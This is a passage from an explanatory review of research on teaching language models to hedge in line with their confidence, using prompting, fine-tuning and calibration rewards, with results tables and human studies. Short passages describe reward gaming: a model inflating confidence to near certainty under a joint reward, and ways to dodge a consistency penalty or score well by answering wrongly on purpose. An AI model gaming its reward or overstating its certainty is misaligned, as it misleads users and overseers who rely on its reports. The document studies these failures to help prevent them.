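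Across ten datasets, these instructions raised a model's average cMFG by up to 0.30 compared with no request for uncertainty, and by up to 0.24 compared with a simple request. Much of the benefit seems to come from the example phrases. On PopQA, a set of trivia questions, GPT-4o-mini scored 0.57 with the simple request, about 0.69 with the examples alone, and 0.75 with the description added. The examples alone gave more than half of the gain for all four models in this comparison.

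MetaFaith requires no training, only a longer prompt, so it works on closed models. It doesn't specifically address later mentions of a claim. An instruction to hedge honestly might carry over to the last line of the server answer, but the study measured how well wording matched confidence, not whether certainty changed within an answer.

### Training a model on its own confidence

*Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* introduces a method called Faithful Uncertainty Tuning. The researchers collect ten of a model's own answers to a question and estimate the confidence of each from how many of the others contradict it. They use a table to match each confidence to a hedge, such as "possible" for 0.4 to 0.55, "likely" for 0.55 to 0.7, and "certain" for above 0.9. A second model works the hedge into the answer, and the researchers train the original model on the results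 without needing to check whether the answers are true.

For OLMo2 13B, a small open model, this method raised cMFG on PopQA from 0.52 to 0.78, compared with 0.58 for a prompt asking the model to express uncertainty. The gain carried over to two other sets of trivia questions. Preparing the data took 15 hours and training took about 2.5 hours on one H100 GPU. Accuracy fell by up to 3.6 percentage points.

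Some of the resulting sentences are strange. On PopQA, 54% of the tuned model's answers used "impossible" or "almost impossible". One sampled answer was "It is almost impossible that Roger Michell directed Two of Us". The table maps that phrase to a confidence between 0.1 and 0.2, so the hedge may well be faithful. But someone with so little confidence in a name would normally say they didn't know.

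Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, replace fixed examples with rewards. The model writes a confidence score after each sentence and earns more when the score matches the agreement among its sampled answers. It also earns rewards for accuracy, calibration and correct formatting. In addition, the model predicts what share of its scores are faithful, and the researchers rate this prediction as

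quality of self-judgement = 1 − (predicted share − actual share)²

A model that predicts 0.9 when the true share is 0.6 gets 1 − 0.3², or 0.91. Among responses that are more faithful than average, training gives extra weight to those with better self-judgement. A separate model then turns the scores into hedges, so a developer can change the style without retraining.

The table shows results averaged over ten datasets. The faithfulness score is a revised cMFG that corrects for models whose confidence covers only a narrow range.

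| Method | Llama-3.1-8B: faithfulness | Accuracy | Qwen3-8B: faithfulness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.60 | 31% | 0.54 | 55% |
| MetaFaith prompt | 0.67 | 28% | 0.63 | 51% |
| Faithful Uncertainty Tuning | 0.66 | 31% | 0.67 | 38% |
| Rewards without self-judgement | 0.77 | 40% | 0.51 | 59% |
| Rewards with self-judgement, as scores | 0.84 | 41% | 0.83 | 57% |
| The same, rewritten as hedges | 0.82 | 41% | 0.83 | 57% |

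Self-judgement made a large difference for Qwen and a modest one for Llama. The comparison with the original Llama may not be exact, because the original's scores on the ten datasets are identical to those in the MetaFaith study, which used the older cMFG and the best prompt for each dataset. Qwen lost 17 points of accuracy after Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, much more than any model lost in the original study of that method, which used different models.

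The reward method needed only 2,000 training questions, all from PopQA, but it also needed known answers, repeated sampling during training, and an extra model call to rewrite each finished response. Human judges preferred its hedges to those from Faithful Uncertainty Tuning at least 95% of the time on each of four criteria, including naturalness and helpfulness.

### Scoring confidence against the truth

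The methods so far mainly compare wording with the model's own confidence. Others compare stated confidence with whether the answer is right. Damani and colleagues call theirs reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, or RLCR. The model gives an answer and a confidence, and receives

reward = correct − (confidence − correct)²

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose that a model's diagnosis of a leak has a 0.7 chance of being right. If the model states 0.7, its expected reward is 0.7 × 0.91 − 0.3 × 0.49, or 0.49. If it states 1, the expected reward is 0.40, and if it states 0.42, it is 0.41. So it does best by stating the true probability.

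The formula also gives a model no incentive to answer wrongly on purpose and state zero confidence. That answer would be perfectly calibrated but would score 0, while an answer with probability *p* of being right, given with stated confidence *p*, scores *p*² on average, which is higher whenever *p* is above zero. This wouldn't hold for every scoring rule. With the logarithmic penalty common in forecasting, an answer with a 50% chance of being right, given with 50% confidence, would score 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, so the deliberately wrong answer would score higher.

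Damani and colleagues found that RLCR reduced calibration error from 0.37 to 0.03 on questions like those in training, with almost no loss of accuracy (62.1% against 63.0%). On unfamiliar datasets, the error fell from 0.46 to 0.21, which is still high. The training requires questions with known answers. It also made responses longer, from an average of 92 tokens to 249, because the model analysed its uncertainty before stating a number. Without that analysis, responses averaged 113 tokens and the error was 0.09.

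RLCR gives one number for a whole answer, which isn't enough for the server answer, where the time of the crash is certain but the cause isn't. In *Think Through Uncertainty*, Liu and Wang (2026) have the model reason, list its claims with a confidence for each, and then write the final answer. During training, a program checks every claim against search results. Another model then corrects the confidence scores and the reasoning behind them, but leaves the claims unchanged. Liu and Wang train the model to prefer the corrected version. They then reward it for making true claims, excluding the tokens that express confidence from that reward.

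The two goals were separated because a single reward for both truth and calibration failed. Under that joint reward, about 95% of the confidence scores ended up above 0.9. As more of the model's claims became true, it could easily score well by giving high confidence to everything. Adding a reward for hedging to ordinary training could fail in the same way.

On biographies, the share of true claims rose from 45.7% to 65.9%, but calibration error also rose, from 0.124 to 0.189. The scores became better at separating true claims from false ones on the two other main benchmarks, but not on biographies. The method needs several rounds of training and a search-based check of many claims. It also handles doubt by leaving out claims below a chosen confidence and printing a number beside the rest. With a threshold of 0.5, the engineer would not be told about a leak with a probability of 0.42.

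*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* edits a model's answers without changing the model. In the best-performing version, the system samples 20 answers, measures how many agree in meaning, and adjusts that figure using past answers whose correctness is known. It then looks up five hedges of about the right strength, and another model rewrites the answer with them. Calibration error fell by up to 58%. A second measure, which estimates how surprised a reader would be to learn whether the answer was right, fell by up to 66%. The paper calls this measure faithfulness, although it compares the wording with whether the answer was right, not with the model's confidence.

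The adjustment used correctness labels for 30% of each dataset. Generating 20 samples per question takes a lot of compute for a chatbot. The same three small models scored both the hedges in the lookup table and the final answers, which probably favours the method, though the researchers checked these models against human ratings.

### The right hedge each time, or the same hedge throughout?

None of these methods directly rewards a model for keeping a hedge when it returns to a claim. Faithful Uncertainty Tuning and metacognitive feedback teach the right level of certainty for each statement. RLCR and the retrieval method set one level for the whole answer, so they can't detect a change within it. Liu and Wang's method comes closest, because its corrected examples change the doubt in the reasoning and the score in the list together, so the preferred version should usually be consistent.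 A separate reward checks the list against the reasoning for invented content, but apparently not for a rise in certainty.

If a model's confidence were stable, the right hedge at each mention would be enough. The change in wording between two mentions can't exceed the sum of three parts:

change in expressed certainty ≤ error at first mention + change in confidence + error at second mention

If the model's confidence in the leak stays at 0.7 and its wording is never off by more than 0.1, both mentions must fall between 0.6 and 0.8, so the hedge can't become a plain statement. Current methods aren't that precise. A faithfulness score of 0.83 implies an average error of about 0.17, so two mentions could differ by as much as 0.34 on average even if confidence stayed the same. That is more than the 0.3 between "likely" at 0.7 and a plain statement at 1. The difference would be smaller if the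 model made similar errors both times.

A model's confidence may also change as it writes. Showing Gemma its own earlier answer was enough to make it more confident, and repeated mentions of an answer can raise its token probability. A training method could reward dropping the hedge if it measured confidence with the earlier text held fixed, as Gani and colleagues did for reasoning steps. Most continuations might then attribute the crash to the leak, which would make "since the leak caused the crash" look faithful.

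Faithful Uncertainty Tuning and metacognitive feedback avoid this by comparing claims with other complete answers to the question, which should give the leak roughly the same target at every mention. But if the model reads the memory log partway through one answer but not in the others, the comparison would penalise a justified rise in certainty.

The tuned OLMo model can hedge the same claim differently in separate answers. Asked several times who directed the film *Anything Else*, it named Woody Allen and described this as "certain", "very likely" and "quite likely", which together cover confidences from 0.7 to 1. If it had repeated the claim within one answer, it might have copied its first hedge. But at least 98% of the answers it was trained on contained a single claim, so its training included few examples of returning to an earlier claim.

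Some evidence suggests that training a model to state the right confidence also makes its confidence more consistent. Damani and colleagues had their model analyse the same answer several times, and its stated confidence mostly varied little. They also collected different answers to the same question and added up the confidence in each. The total shouldn't exceed 1 if only one answer can be right. With RLCR, the totals were close to 1 on questions like those in training. On unfamiliar questions they were often higher, though still nearer to 1 than after ordinary right-or-wrong training. RLCR doesn't reward either kind of consistency, so it seems to have produced some of it indirectly. Neither test measured whether confidence stays the same between two mentions in one answer.

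A developer could also penalize inconsistency by subtracting points when the stated certainty of a claim rises between mentions by more than the evidence in between justifies. The original server answer would lose 0.58, the gap between 0.42 and 1. If this were the only penalty, the model could easily avoid it by stating the leak as fact from the start or never mentioning it again. The developer would therefore also need to reward the right hedge at the first mention, and would need a reliable judge of the evidence in between.

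### The cost of hedging more

People may not want more hedges. The raters' choices lean slightly against them, and the favourable human results for the new methods don't show otherwise. Judges preferred MetaFaith's answers 83% of the time over those from a simpler prompt that also asked for uncertainty. The comparison between metacognitive feedback and Faithful Uncertainty Tuning also involved two kinds of hedged answers. Both results suggest that people prefer good hedges to bad ones, but they may still prefer none at all.

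Heavy hedging also makes important warnings harder to notice. If the server answer said that the crash "probably" happened at 4:10 and that customers "likely" lost no data, the "possibly" before the leak would no longer stand out, even though only the cause is really in doubt.

Zhou and colleagues measured how much misplaced hedges and boosters hurt people's performance in a trivia game. Groups of 25 played 50 rounds each, deciding whether to trust an AI helper or look up the answer, and learned after each round whether they had decided well. During the first 20 rounds, the helper hedged five right answers for one group and gave five wrong answers confidently for another. In the remaining rounds, its wording always correctly indicated whether its answer was right.

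The group that saw needless hedges made good decisions 66% of the time in the early rounds, compared with 76% for the group that saw confident errors. In the later rounds, the group that saw needless hedges reached 98%, while the other group reached only 86%. People who had seen confident errors also became slightly more willing to trust hedged answers, all of which were wrong. The groups were small, and people might have lost patience with a helper that kept hedging everything. Still, the result suggests that too many hedges do less lasting damage than misplaced confidence.

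In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona and colleagues argue that models can avoid much of this trade-off by hedging only the claims they are unsure of, and only as strongly as their confidence warrants. The server answer would then hedge the cause and state the times plainly. That seems right, but it depends on the model having useful confidence to report. A model that is wrongly sure of the leak would state it plainly and still be faithful to its confidence. The 54% of trivia answers marked "impossible" or "almost impossible" also show that a faithful hedge can be unhelpful when the better reply is "I don't know".

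A text can also keep a hedge without repeating it, because an earlier "may" can cover a later sentence. A method that scores each sentence separately might miss this and add a hedge the reader doesn't need.
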